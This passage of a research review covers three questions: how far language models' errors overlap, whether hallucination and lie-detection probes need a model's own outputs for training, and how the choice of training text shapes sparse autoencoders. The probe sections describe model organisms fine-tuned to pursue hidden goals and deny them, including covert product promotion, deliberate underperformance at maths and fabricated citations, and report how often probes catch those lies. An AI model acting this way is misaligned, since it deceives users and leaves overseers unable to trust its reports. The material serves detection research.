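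Models from the same developer also agreed more often, but accuracy still had an effect after Kim and colleagues accounted for this. Undisclosed connections are harder to rule out. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

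Goel and colleagues also found that similarity between models rose with accuracy, testing 130 models on two benchmarks. Their measure extends error consistency by counting different wrong options as disagreement and accounting for the probability a model gives each option. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

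Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate how much models have in common, since two models that both favour option C when unsure will often agree. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) rotated the answer options for 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their results, apart from overall skill, was a preference for particular letters. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it is unlikely to explain the similarity among the most accurate models.

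Recent models also fail on many of the same questions. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test of classifying financial passages, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each misclassified 35 of 483 passages. They had 27 errors in common, which gives a J of 0.63, compared with about 0.04 expected by chance. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-12B had a J of 0.58. Correcting for accuracy gives a k of about 0.75 for the first pair and 0.68 for the second, so the stronger pair was only slightly more alike on this test.

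When models are right on more than 90 per cent of a test, ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions can cause a large share of their errors. *FinGREAT* does not determine whether ambiguous passages, training data or something else caused the shared errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 frontier models in a pool failed the same questions, about 3 per cent of the total, which is more than the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Faulty questions could explain this, but so could real gaps that all the models share.

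Models can also make the same mistake on a question that another model gets right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Yet 98.4 per cent of questions had a correct answer from at least one of the 15 models, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent.

The similarity among frontier models may not extend to the open-weight models whose activations outside researchers can study. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. Errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, but at 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight one. If the same holds for factual questions, the questions an open-weight model gets wrong would be a poor guide to those a frontier model gets wrong.

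### Open-ended answers

Evidence from open-ended answers is more mixed. In *HalluScore* (2026), a set of factual questions, the questions that Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet got wrong overlapped by 61.6 per cent, but GPT-5's overlap with other models was often below 35 per cent. GPT-5 made fewer errors, which alone can lower an overlap, so its low figures may not contradict the trend on multiple-choice tests. If one model fails 10 per cent of questions and another fails 40 per cent, their J cannot exceed 0.25, even if the second fails every question that the first does.

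Models can invent names for software packages that do not exist, which allows a stricter comparison. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) compared the invented names from several recent models and found an average J of 0.22. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a J of only 0.18, although they come from the same developer. Even 0.18 is far above chance, given how many names a model could invent, but most of the names differed between models.

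The amount of overlap also depends on the kind of error. For Rust code, *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports an average J of 0.44 for invented modules and 0.16 for other invented names. The paper suggests that gaps in the training data may lead different models to invent the same modules, while the other errors depend more on the context and the model.

The WACK results show a similar difference. From the share of TriviaQA questions each model knows, and a J of 0.8 between those sets, we calculate that Llama and Mistral both fail the knowledge test on about 27 per cent of questions and that at least one fails on 42 per cent. Their failures therefore have a J of about 0.65, close to that of the two frontier models on financial passages. But their errors on questions both know have a J of at most 0.36. So high overlap in ordinary wrong answers, even among frontier models, is weak evidence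 that errors despite knowledge would carry over from one model to another.

*The Detectability Gap* (2026) shows that two models can fail the same prompts in different ways. It compared two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, on 600 prompts. Both were right or both were wrong on 90.2 per cent of them. The study also used repeated samples from each model to sort wrong answers into two types, "Ghost" and "Flickering". Of the 347 prompts that both models got wrong, 149, or 43 per cent, had the same error type in both. Chance would produce about 39 per cent, given how common each type was in each model. The exact proportions depend on how the researchers decide that two sampled answers are equivalent, but on these figures, the type of error in one model barely helps to predict the type in the other.

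## Does a detector need examples from the model it watches?

Mistral, Llama and Gemma make different errors on facts stored in all three, so many of the "error" labels in a dataset built for one of them would be false for another. A hallucination detector is often a probe trained on labelled examples of true and false answers. If the probe has to be trained on errors from the model it watches, researchers must collect and label new examples for every model.

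The published results seem to conflict. Simhi and colleagues found that probes did better when trained on the studied model's own errors. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, found that a probe for one model could learn almost as well from another model's text. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained lie detectors for nine models on a single shared dataset. Many of the scores below are AUROCs, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie or error higher than a randomly chosen honest or correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

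Copying a finished probe to another model does not seem to work. In a small pilot, *CHORD* (2026) tested three published types of hallucination detector on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B. These models' hidden states have the same length, so a probe fitted to one can run on the others unchanged. Every type did well on the model it was fitted to but scored close to chance on the other two. This is probably because networks can encode the same distinction along different directions, and a probe's weights describe a direction in only one network. In the experiments below, researchers therefore fit a new probe to each model's activations and vary only the text and labels.

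### Probes trained on a model's own errors

Simhi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the three WACK labels: factually correct, error despite knowledge and error from ignorance. The classifiers read the hidden state at the last token of the answer. Each label had up to 1,000 examples, 70 per cent of them used for training. With the Snowballing prompt, which puts wrong answers before the question, the classifiers chose the right label 60 to 70 per cent of the time. With the milder prompts they were right about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The hidden states therefore carry some information about why an answer is wrong, but not enough to sort individual answers reliably.

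To test whether the source of the examples matters, Simhi and colleagues also built a shared dataset, as earlier hallucination research usually had. For each question, they took the correct answer and a plausible wrong one that Mistral wrote on request. For the question of which planet has a great red spot, they labelled the text with "Jupiter" as correct and the text with "Saturn" as a hallucination, whichever model they were studying. They then put the Snowballing examples before the text in both datasets and tested every probe on the same task, separating the studied model's errors despite knowledge from its correct answers.

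Probes trained on the shared set did worse than those trained on the model's own examples for all three models (Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and both datasets (TriviaQA and Natural Questions), though the size of the gap varied.

Simhi and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Probes trained on model-specific data could often predict whether an error would follow. On Mistral, probes trained on the shared set did no better than chance, and sometimes worse.

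However, the shared set could not have passed the early-warning test. It pairs each question with both a right and a wrong answer, and a model's hidden state at the end of a question cannot depend on words that come later, so a probe cannot use that state to predict which answer will be inserted. Training at one position and testing at another also hurt probes trained on the model's own errors. Those trained at the end of Mistral's answers reached 60 to 70 per cent at some layers when giving early warnings on TriviaQA, but did poorly on Natural Questions.

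### What else differed between the two sets

The comparison at the end of the answer is fairer, but the two training sets still differ in ways other than the model they came from.

The wrong answers in the shared set came from a prompt that gave Mistral the correct answer and asked for an incorrect one. Those in the model-specific set are the studied model's own most probable answers. This difference could change what a probe learns. A model will often have given "Saturn" a low probability as the answer to the question about the red spot, so a probe can succeed on the shared set by detecting unlikely answers. That method is little use on the model's own errors, because the model gave those answers the highest probability.

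The shared set is also not filtered by what the studied model knows, so it includes questions that the model cannot answer, while the test contains only questions that it can. In the model-specific set, errors and correct answers come from different questions. If the errors fall mostly on facts that the model knows less firmly, a probe can score well by recognising those facts. It would then be predicting errors from the question, which is useful for a warning but would do little to explain how the errors happen.

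Simhi and colleagues note that the shared set gave Mistral's probes no advantage, even though Mistral had written the wrong answers. They take this as further support for model-specific data. It is also evidence that authorship was not the main problem, since Mistral's probes learned from Mistral's own text and still did badly. How the wrong answers were produced seems to matter more.

A more direct test would be to train one probe for Gemma on the examples that WACK selected for Llama and another on Gemma's own, then try both on Gemma's errors. No published study seems to have done this for errors despite knowledge. The researcher would have to decide whether to keep Llama's answers in the text or have Gemma write its own. For example, Llama normally names Helmut Kohl as the first chancellor of united Germany, but after the Snowballing examples it answered "John F. Kennedy". That answer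 is still wrong if the text keeps it, but Gemma might never have given it. If Gemma writes its own answer, it may well write "Helmut Kohl", and the label "error" would then be false.

False labels need not ruin a probe. Consider a simple one that uses the difference between the average hidden state for errors, μ_E, and for correct answers, μ_C. Suppose that a share a of the copied errors are really correct answers in the second model, that a share b of the copied correct answers are really errors, and that the false labels follow no other pattern. The difference that the researcher measures is then

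(1 − a − b)(μ_E − μ_C)

This points in the right direction but is shorter. If a is 0.6, which is plausible given how little these errors overlap between models, and b is 0.1, it is 30 per cent of its proper length. The researcher would then need about 11 times as many examples (1/0.3²) to estimate the direction equally well. Such errors are already scarce, so the extra examples would be hard to find. More data also would not correct false labels that follow a pattern.

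### Does it matter who wrote the text?

Text is on-policy if the studied model produced it, and off-policy if people or other models did. Kirch and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on the two kinds of text across several behaviours. They report that off-policy training data reduces performance less for probes of behaviours visible in the text than for probes of deception or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They also report that a change of domain can reduce performance more than a change in who or what wrote the text.

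Earlier work had found that detectors performed much worse when trained on artificial examples. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, had Llama-2-13B summarise news articles, continue conversations using a supplied fact, and describe restaurants from lists of attributes. Annotators marked everything the source did not support. For instance, the model placed one restaurant "by the riverside" when its listing gave only a name and a price range.

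The researchers also used artificial errors, made by editing a reference text or its source. One source called Elvis Presley one of the most significant cultural icons of the twentieth century. They changed it to call him one of the least well-known musicians, so it no longer supported an existing reply about his fame.

The table gives F1 scores for detecting unsupported responses by Llama-2-13B. F1 combines the share of errors that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Random guessing can score highly when errors are common, so the last column gives its F1 score at the guessing rate that scores best.

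| Task | Trained on the model's responses | Trained on edited text | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Training on edited text lowered the probe's score by 0.09 to 0.19, and on the restaurant data the probe did no better than guessing. For the summaries, the edited set was also smaller and followed different annotation rules, which may explain part of the drop. Simhi and colleagues cite this study as consistent with their own result, but it has the same confound, because it compares a model's real errors with constructed ones.

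CH-Wang and colleagues came closer to testing whether models can share examples. They ran Llama-2-13B's responses through Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B and trained probes on the hidden states of each. They found no statistically significant difference in detection between the three sizes. This is an easy case because the models belong to one family. Switching models also could not make the labels false, because whether an article supports a summary does not depend on which model processes it.

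Obeso and colleagues provide the best evidence of transfer across model families. They asked five models for long, detailed answers on subjects such as biology, court cases and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked which names, dates and citations in the answers had support. These labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of 50, and in a test with planted errors the procedure found 81 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged items. Even so, a probe for Mistral-Small-24B scored within 0.02 AUROC of its usual result when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers instead of Mistral's own.

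These labels describe the world, so a fabricated court case gets the same label whichever model reads about it. Obeso and colleagues did not check whether the model that wrote the fabrication had the correct information. Their result therefore does not contradict the one about errors that models make despite having the correct information.

A related experiment used each of the five models, with its probe, as a reader of the other models' answers. Scores were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for a model reading its own answers. Larger readers did better, and every reader did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model lacks the facts needed to catch a large one's errors. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also found that the reader's size mattered more than whether it had written the answers itself. On TriviaQA, the best detector for a model's answers was usually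 based on Qwen3-32B, the largest model available, although patterns specific to the model that wrote the answers also helped.

### Changes of subject and format

Changing the kind of text can hurt a probe's performance more than changing which model wrote it. Obeso and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on short trivia answers and tested them on long answers. However many trivia examples they used, these probes scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than probes trained on long answers. In the reverse test, training on long answers and testing on short ones, the loss was less than 0.05. Both losses are larger than the 0.02 lost by using another model's text.

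*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports bigger losses in BioMistral-7B, a medical model. A detector trained on artificially generated questions from PubMedQA, a dataset about research abstracts, scored 0.95 on questions of the same type but 0.50 and 0.47 on two sets of medical exam questions. The exam questions were harder for any detector, and even those trained on the exam sets reached only 0.72 and 0.66. A fair estimate of the loss from changing question sets is therefore about 0.2, which is still enough to make the detector useless.

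Other changes have smaller effects. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) moved a linear probe between two collections of news summaries and found little loss in performance. When Simhi and colleagues trained probes on errors from the Snowballing prompt and tested them on errors from the Alice-Bob prompt, accuracy at the fifteenth layer fell by about 5 percentage points on average. Other studies therefore support the second part of Kirch and colleagues' claim well, as long as a change of "domain" means a change of task and not just a different news source.

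On-policy text can still help where it is easy to get. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the oracle learns partly by predicting the surrounding text from the activations. Its score, adjusted for chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.274 when the activations came from the studied model's own reasoning instead of from web pages. The paper suggests that an oracle can often predict the rest of a web page from the earlier text, with little knowledge of what the model is representing. But some of this modest gain may have come from switching to step-by-step reasoning, which is a different kind of writing from web pages.

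### Labels that the context settles

Kirch and colleagues found off-policy training data least promising for detecting deception, which is also where a copied label is most likely to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by not considering intent. They look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements in the model's final reply that the model believes to be false, given everything that came before the reply.

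They accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believes:

- The context contains clear evidence, such as a tool result that contradicts the statement.
- The model gives a different answer once researchers remove a pressure or incentive from the prompt.
- The model's training required it to learn the fact in question.

A label is contextual when the evidence for it is in the context, so anyone can check it from the transcript and it is the same for every model. Otherwise the label is introspective, and researchers need to know something about the particular model to check it. Hollinsworth and colleagues make an exception for well-known facts, which they call pseudo-contextual because any competent model will believe them. The WACK label "error despite knowledge" depends on what one model answers under a neutral prompt, so it behaves like an introspective label when researchers reuse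 it for another model.

The FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. The context of each transcript determines its label. About three-quarters of the transcripts extend older datasets with a follow-up question. In one family, the assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". Whether that reply is true depends on the first answer, so a probe can't succeed by reacting to the word alone. An audit that used Claude Fable 5's judgement as the standard estimated that 0.74 per cent of the labels were wrong.

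Almost all of this text is off-policy for the nine models that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied, which were five sizes of Qwen3.5 (2 to 397 billion parameters), three sizes of Nemotron-3, and Kimi K3. Qwen3.5-122B wrote 3 per cent of the transcripts, Nemotron-3 Super wrote 0.7 per cent, and the other seven models wrote none. The researchers ran the same transcripts through every model and trained new probes on each model's activations. The four types of probe ranged from sets of linear classifiers to the axial probe, a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. At the same rate of false alarms, the best of these probes also flagged covert sabotage by AI agents more often than language models that read the agents' actions did.

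### When the same denial is a lie or the truth

Training on contextual labels would be of limited use if the probes caught only lies that a careful reader could spot anyway. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore tested the probes on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. They used eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Seven came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth, which steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs.

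The researchers asked each model organism about its own goal, where a denial is a lie, and about goals it did not have, where a denial is honest. In the clearest comparison, two organisms denied having a particular goal that only one of them had. Even after the researchers removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure, the axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A reader could not have told them apart from the text without knowing how each model was trained.

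That comparison used the Bird Labs organism, which turned out to be the easiest of the eight. The table shows the full results. "Self-report" is a baseline without a probe that prompts the model with "Did you respond truthfully?" and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

| Hidden behaviour | Axial probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Lies the probe catches at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
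| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Steers towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers' work | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Fabricates citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

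Shared training data was clearly good enough to detect most of these lies, but it may not have been needed, since self-report requires no training examples and has the same median AUROC as the probe, 0.91. At a 2 per cent false alarm rate, the probe missed more than half the lies in the median case. The test includes only lies where the model's reasoning, which the researchers later removed, had revealed the hidden goal. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but lies that a model tells without such reasoning may be harder to detect.

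Cooney and colleagues had tried an on-policy approach with the same seven organisms, training a probe on each organism's own statements about which country a city is in, some honest and some lies told on instruction. The median AUROC was 0.75. The axial probe trained on FIBS reached 0.94 on a similar test, with the written reasoning left in. Some of that advantage comes from the probe's design, because simple linear probes trained on FIBS had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The questions and the honest examples also differed. Even so, training on a large and varied set of other models' text worked at least about as well as training on a narrow set of the model's own.

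### Two weaker tests of belief

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran two other tests that they class as introspective. In one, they asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if all ten answers agreed. They then added a hint that the answer key marked a different option. If the model argued for that option without mentioning the hint in its answer, they counted the answer as deceptive. For Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more, the axial probe and self-report both separated deceptive from honest answers almost perfectly.

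The labels here come from testing each model. But an answer that a model gives ten times out of ten will often be correct, so a probe that only detects wrong answers could also do well.

The other test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. All four types of probe scored at least 0.98 on Kimi K3 and on every Qwen3.5 model except the smallest, where they scored between 0.61 and 0.80. Self-report scored lower on the Qwen models, at 0.70 to 0.96, so the trained probes added something. But Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers by judging whether they were false, and nobody checked what each model believed. The honest answers also came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so the probes may have been partly distinguishing topics.

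The multiple-choice test also showed that an alarm threshold set on shared data can produce many false alarms on some models. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their threshold so that 5 per cent of honest FIBS transcripts would exceed it. On the larger models, the axial probe then caught 53 to 97 per cent of the deceptive answers and wrongly flagged at most 7 per cent of the honest ones. But on Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, two of the probe types wrongly flagged 20 to 97 per cent of honest answers. Anyone who trains a probe on shared data should at least check the threshold on honest answers from the model it will watch.

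### Sharing the training data but not the test

One possible way to reconcile these findings is that researchers can share training data between models when the labels are the same for every model, but must make test labels about belief separately for each model. The successes of Obeso and colleagues, of CH-Wang and colleagues across model sizes, and of FIBS all fit this condition for sharing training data. The transcript doesn't have to settle the label, since Obeso and colleagues needed a web search to label their text.

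That condition is not sufficient. The shared set of Simhi and colleagues meets it, since "Saturn" is a wrong answer for every model, but probes trained on the set still did badly on errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer. The labels were correct but marked a different distinction from the one in the test. FIBS may have avoided this problem because it is large and varied, or because its probes read larger models.

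It is also possible that FIBS would fail on the WACK errors, though no one seems to have tried it. A model tells a knowing falsehood only if it believes the statement is false while making it. Gemma correctly names Bathsheba as the mother of Solomon under a neutral prompt. After the Snowballing examples it answers "Mary", but this does not show that it represents "Mary" as false while writing it. It may just be continuing a pattern of wrong answers. If so, a lie detector would have nothing to detect, and a probe for such errors might still need examples from Gemma.

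The case for separate test labels is stronger. Cooney and colleagues discuss an argument by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda that model organisms may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about, and report evidence of their own for this concern, including failures of introspection in Llama 3.3 70B. If an organism does not believe that it has a hidden goal, its denial is honest and the label "lie" is false. Suppose that a share m of the labelled lies are really honest and score like other honest answers. A detector whose true AUROC is A will then appear to have

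measured AUROC = (1 − m)A + m/2

For the organism that underperforms at maths, the probe scored 0.63. A perfect detector would get this score if 74 per cent of the responses labelled as lies were actually honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that something like this happened, because the organism may not believe it has the goal when the conversation doesn't mention it.

But false labels can't be the whole explanation. An activation oracle scored 0.80 on the same denials. By the formula, no detector could score that high if more than 40 per cent of the labels were false, so a perfect probe would also have scored at least 0.80. On these assumptions, the probe missed some real lies. In a further experiment, the probe's score rose to 0.93 when an example of the organism's hidden behaviour was placed earlier in the conversation. The researchers conclude that the probe can detect this lie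 in at least some settings. However, the example puts evidence of the behaviour into the context, which makes the test more like the contextual cases the probe was trained on.

Even labels made for the right model can be wrong in a different context. The Bird Labs organism promotes the company only when a line in the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. It denies this goal to free-tier users in much the same words, but those denials are true because it has no such goal in that setting. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the denials to enterprise customers and 2 per cent of those to free users. Labelling every denial from this model as a lie would have made the second figure look like a failure of the probe.

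Test sets can be far smaller than training sets, so making one for each model is realistic. For the model organism that fabricates citations, 108 lies and 495 honest denials were enough to place the probe's AUROC between 0.87 and 0.95 with 95 per cent confidence.

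## Does the text used to train a sparse autoencoder have to suit the model?

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but the activations it learns from depend on the text that researchers run through the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), that text came from the Pile, and the autoencoders learned from 5 to 50 million activations.

Researchers still mostly use general text. *SAEPO* (2026) used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages, for its Qwen3 models. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) also studied Qwen3 models, but used a sample of the training text for a different model, SmolLM2. Both choices assume that an autoencoder for Qwen3 does not need text chosen for Qwen3.

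### Features that the text leaves out

An autoencoder has a fixed number of features, and training favours those that reduce its average loss the most. Suppose that a feature fires on a share p of the training tokens and lowers the loss by g each time. Its average benefit is

benefit = p × g

If a feature fires on one token in 100,000 in web text but one in 500 in chat logs, learning it reduces an autoencoder's average loss 200 times as much on chat logs. An autoencoder trained on web text may use its limited number of latents for more common features instead.

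*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. When some features were more frequent than others, all four types captured only the most frequent ones. Three of the types recovered almost none of the true features, although they explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance in the activations. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the true features.

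Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, found a similar problem in a real model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. (SAE is the usual abbreviation for sparse autoencoder.) They trained one autoencoder on the Pile and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 features and 400 million tokens of training text. The table shows how much of the variance each one explained:

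| Training text | Tested on chat | Tested on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

The difference was much larger for refusal. Earlier work had found a direction in chat models' hidden states that controls whether they refuse a request. The Pile autoencoder needed more than 32 features to approximate this direction better than a single feature from the chat autoencoder did. The post suggests that harmful requests are rare in the Pile, while general text about harm is more common. The closest Pile feature did seem to respond to mentions of harm rather than to requests the model would refuse. This evidence comes from one small model, with one autoencoder for each kind of text.

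Specialised text has drawbacks too. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that autoencoders for GPT-2 small had higher precision when trained on text from the same source as the test data, but higher recall when trained on general text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues for specialised training, and reports that autoencoders trained on medical text found more specific and interpretable medical features than Gemma Scope, a general-purpose set. A commenter on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* guesses that training on very narrow text would make an autoencoder split a few concepts into many niche features.

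### Features that come from the text

The autoencoder's training text can also be unfamiliar to the model, for example because the model's own training data had no text in that format. The model still produces activations for this text, and the autoencoder has to reconstruct them. Some of the autoencoder's features may then describe regularities in the text rather than distinctions that the model normally uses.

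Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, describe the mismatch geometrically. A model's activations are strongest along a limited number of directions, and a change of text can rotate these directions away from those that the autoencoder learned. Let Δ be the distance between the two sets of r directions. The extra reconstruction loss, compared with the best possible set of r directions, then satisfies

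(γ/2)Δ² ≤ extra loss ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2)Δ²

Here λ₁ and λ_d measure the strength of the new activations along their strongest and weakest directions, and γ is the drop in strength between direction r and the next. If γ is above zero, any mismatch increases the loss. This explains why an autoencoder fits unfamiliar text badly but doesn't show that its features are artefacts.

Other evidence suggests that artefacts are possible. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes a finding by Heap and colleagues that autoencoders can do surprisingly well on some standard measures even when the language model has random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, so the structure the autoencoder finds must come from the text or the network's design.

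### FaithfulSAE

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid text unlike what a model had learned from by having each model generate the training set for its sparse autoencoder. They prompted the model with only the special token that marks the beginning of a text. The output follows the model's probabilities, so it should resemble the text the model learned from, even if the developer has not published that text.

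They then trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of this text (150 million for Llama 3.1 8B). For comparison, they trained others with the same settings on web text or on instruction data (requests and answers). They trained every autoencoder twice, from different random starting weights (seeds).

Their first measure is stability across seeds. Every feature has a vector that it adds to the reconstruction. Cho and colleagues paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one, so as to make the total cosine similarity between paired vectors as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its pair had a similarity of at least 0.7:

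shared feature ratio = shared features / all features

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same text normally learn somewhat different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30 per cent of them, although only the random seed differed. Cho and colleagues expected even less overlap when the text doesn't suit the model.

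The second measure, the fake feature ratio, uses random sequences of tokens. Such sequences have no meaning, so a feature that stands for a real concept should seldom fire on them. Cho and colleagues call a feature fake if it fires on them more than 10 per cent of the time:

fake feature ratio = fake features / all features

They first compared self-generated text with instruction data on two Pythia models that had no instruction tuning. They also trained each model's autoencoder on text from the other model, which comes closest to testing whether self-generated text transfers. The table gives the shared feature ratios:

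| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| The other Pythia model's | 68.9% | 22.9% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct (instructions) | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN (instructions) | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The model's own text gave the most stable features in both cases, but on Pythia 1.4B it was barely better than two of the instruction sets. Cho and colleagues attribute the differences to how unfamiliar each text is to the model. The second row doesn't fit this explanation well. Both Pythia models learned from the Pile, so text from one should be much more familiar to the other than instruction data is. Yet for Pythia 1.4B, Alpaca and Open-Instruct gave more stable features than text from Pythia 2.8B. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so small differences may be due to chance.

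### Self-generated text against web text

Cho and colleagues compared self-generated text with the Pile and FineWeb, a large web corpus, on more models. In the table, we converted the fake feature ratios into numbers of features because the ratios are all below 1 per cent. Each cell gives the results for the model's own text, the Pile and FineWeb, in that order.

| Model | Shared features (%) | Number of fake features | Total features |
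|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 52.6 / 54.1 / 52.1 | 14 / 15 / 20 | 12,288 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2 / 57.8 / 57.9 | 5 / 6 / 9 | 14,336 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8 / 38.9 / 42.3 | 100 / 105 / 111 | 18,432 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4 / 22.2 / 22.5 | 35 / 54 / 50 | 18,432 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 / 10.7 / 9.4 | 68 / 88 / 90 | 16,384 |
| Pythia 1.4B | – | 56 / 56 / 55 | 14,336 |
| Pythia 2.8B | – | 72 / 69 / 67 | 15,360 |

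Self-generated text beat web text on stability only once, against FineWeb on GPT-2 Small. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is diverse enough to cover what the models learned, and that larger self-generated datasets might do better.

Self-generated text produced fewer fake features in five of the seven models. The exceptions were the Pythia models, perhaps because they were trained on the Pile, which overlaps with FineWeb. But even in Llama 3.1 8B, the difference from the Pile was only about 20 features out of 16,384. The measure is also crude: a feature might fire on random tokens because it tracks something present in any text, such as a token's position, and the measure misses artefacts of the training text that seldom fire on random tokens.

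Cho and colleagues also trained classifiers on the reconstructed activations, to see how much useful information the autoencoders preserved. The tasks were to classify film reviews and Yelp reviews by sentiment, and sentences by whether they were grammatical. Training the autoencoders on self-generated text gave the highest accuracy in 12 of 18 comparisons, but by more than a percentage point in only one. In three of the other six, it trailed by more than a point. The largest gap was on film reviews with Gemma, where accuracy was 77.3 per cent with self-generated text and 83.9 per cent with FineWeb.

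In a further test, they replaced Llama 3.1 8B's activations with each autoencoder's reconstructions. The model's predictions worsened more with the autoencoder trained on FineWeb than with the one trained on self-generated text, while the one trained on the Pile did about as well as the self-generated-text autoencoder. For these models, then, self-generated text has no clear advantage over a broad web corpus.

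### Changing the text and changing the model

The text may not have to suit one particular model, since chat text also helped with a close relative of the chat model. Kissane and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, before its chat training, and used them to reconstruct the chat model's refusal direction. An autoencoder trained on the base model with chat text did better than one trained on the chat model itself with the Pile. The replies in the chat text, LMSYS-Chat-1M, came from various other models, so the text could help without being the model's own. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* suggests that Qwen's own replies might have worked even better, but the researchers did not try them.

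*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) has since confirmed that the text matters, using six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The autoencoders were trained on base models with general text. Applying them to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5 per cent, and applying them to the chat model as well added another 2 to 3 per cent. The Qwen models showed little loss from either change, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

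*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, another post by Kissane and colleagues (2024), reported that autoencoders trained on one version of Mistral-7B or Qwen 1.5 0.5B also worked on the other, apart from a few tokens with unusually large activations. They failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in chat training. Kissane and colleagues took the successes as a sign that the two versions' activations were very similar. Galichin and colleagues correct this explanation. They found that activations differed substantially for about 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on the layer, but that the autoencoders could still reconstruct them using a different selection of the same features.

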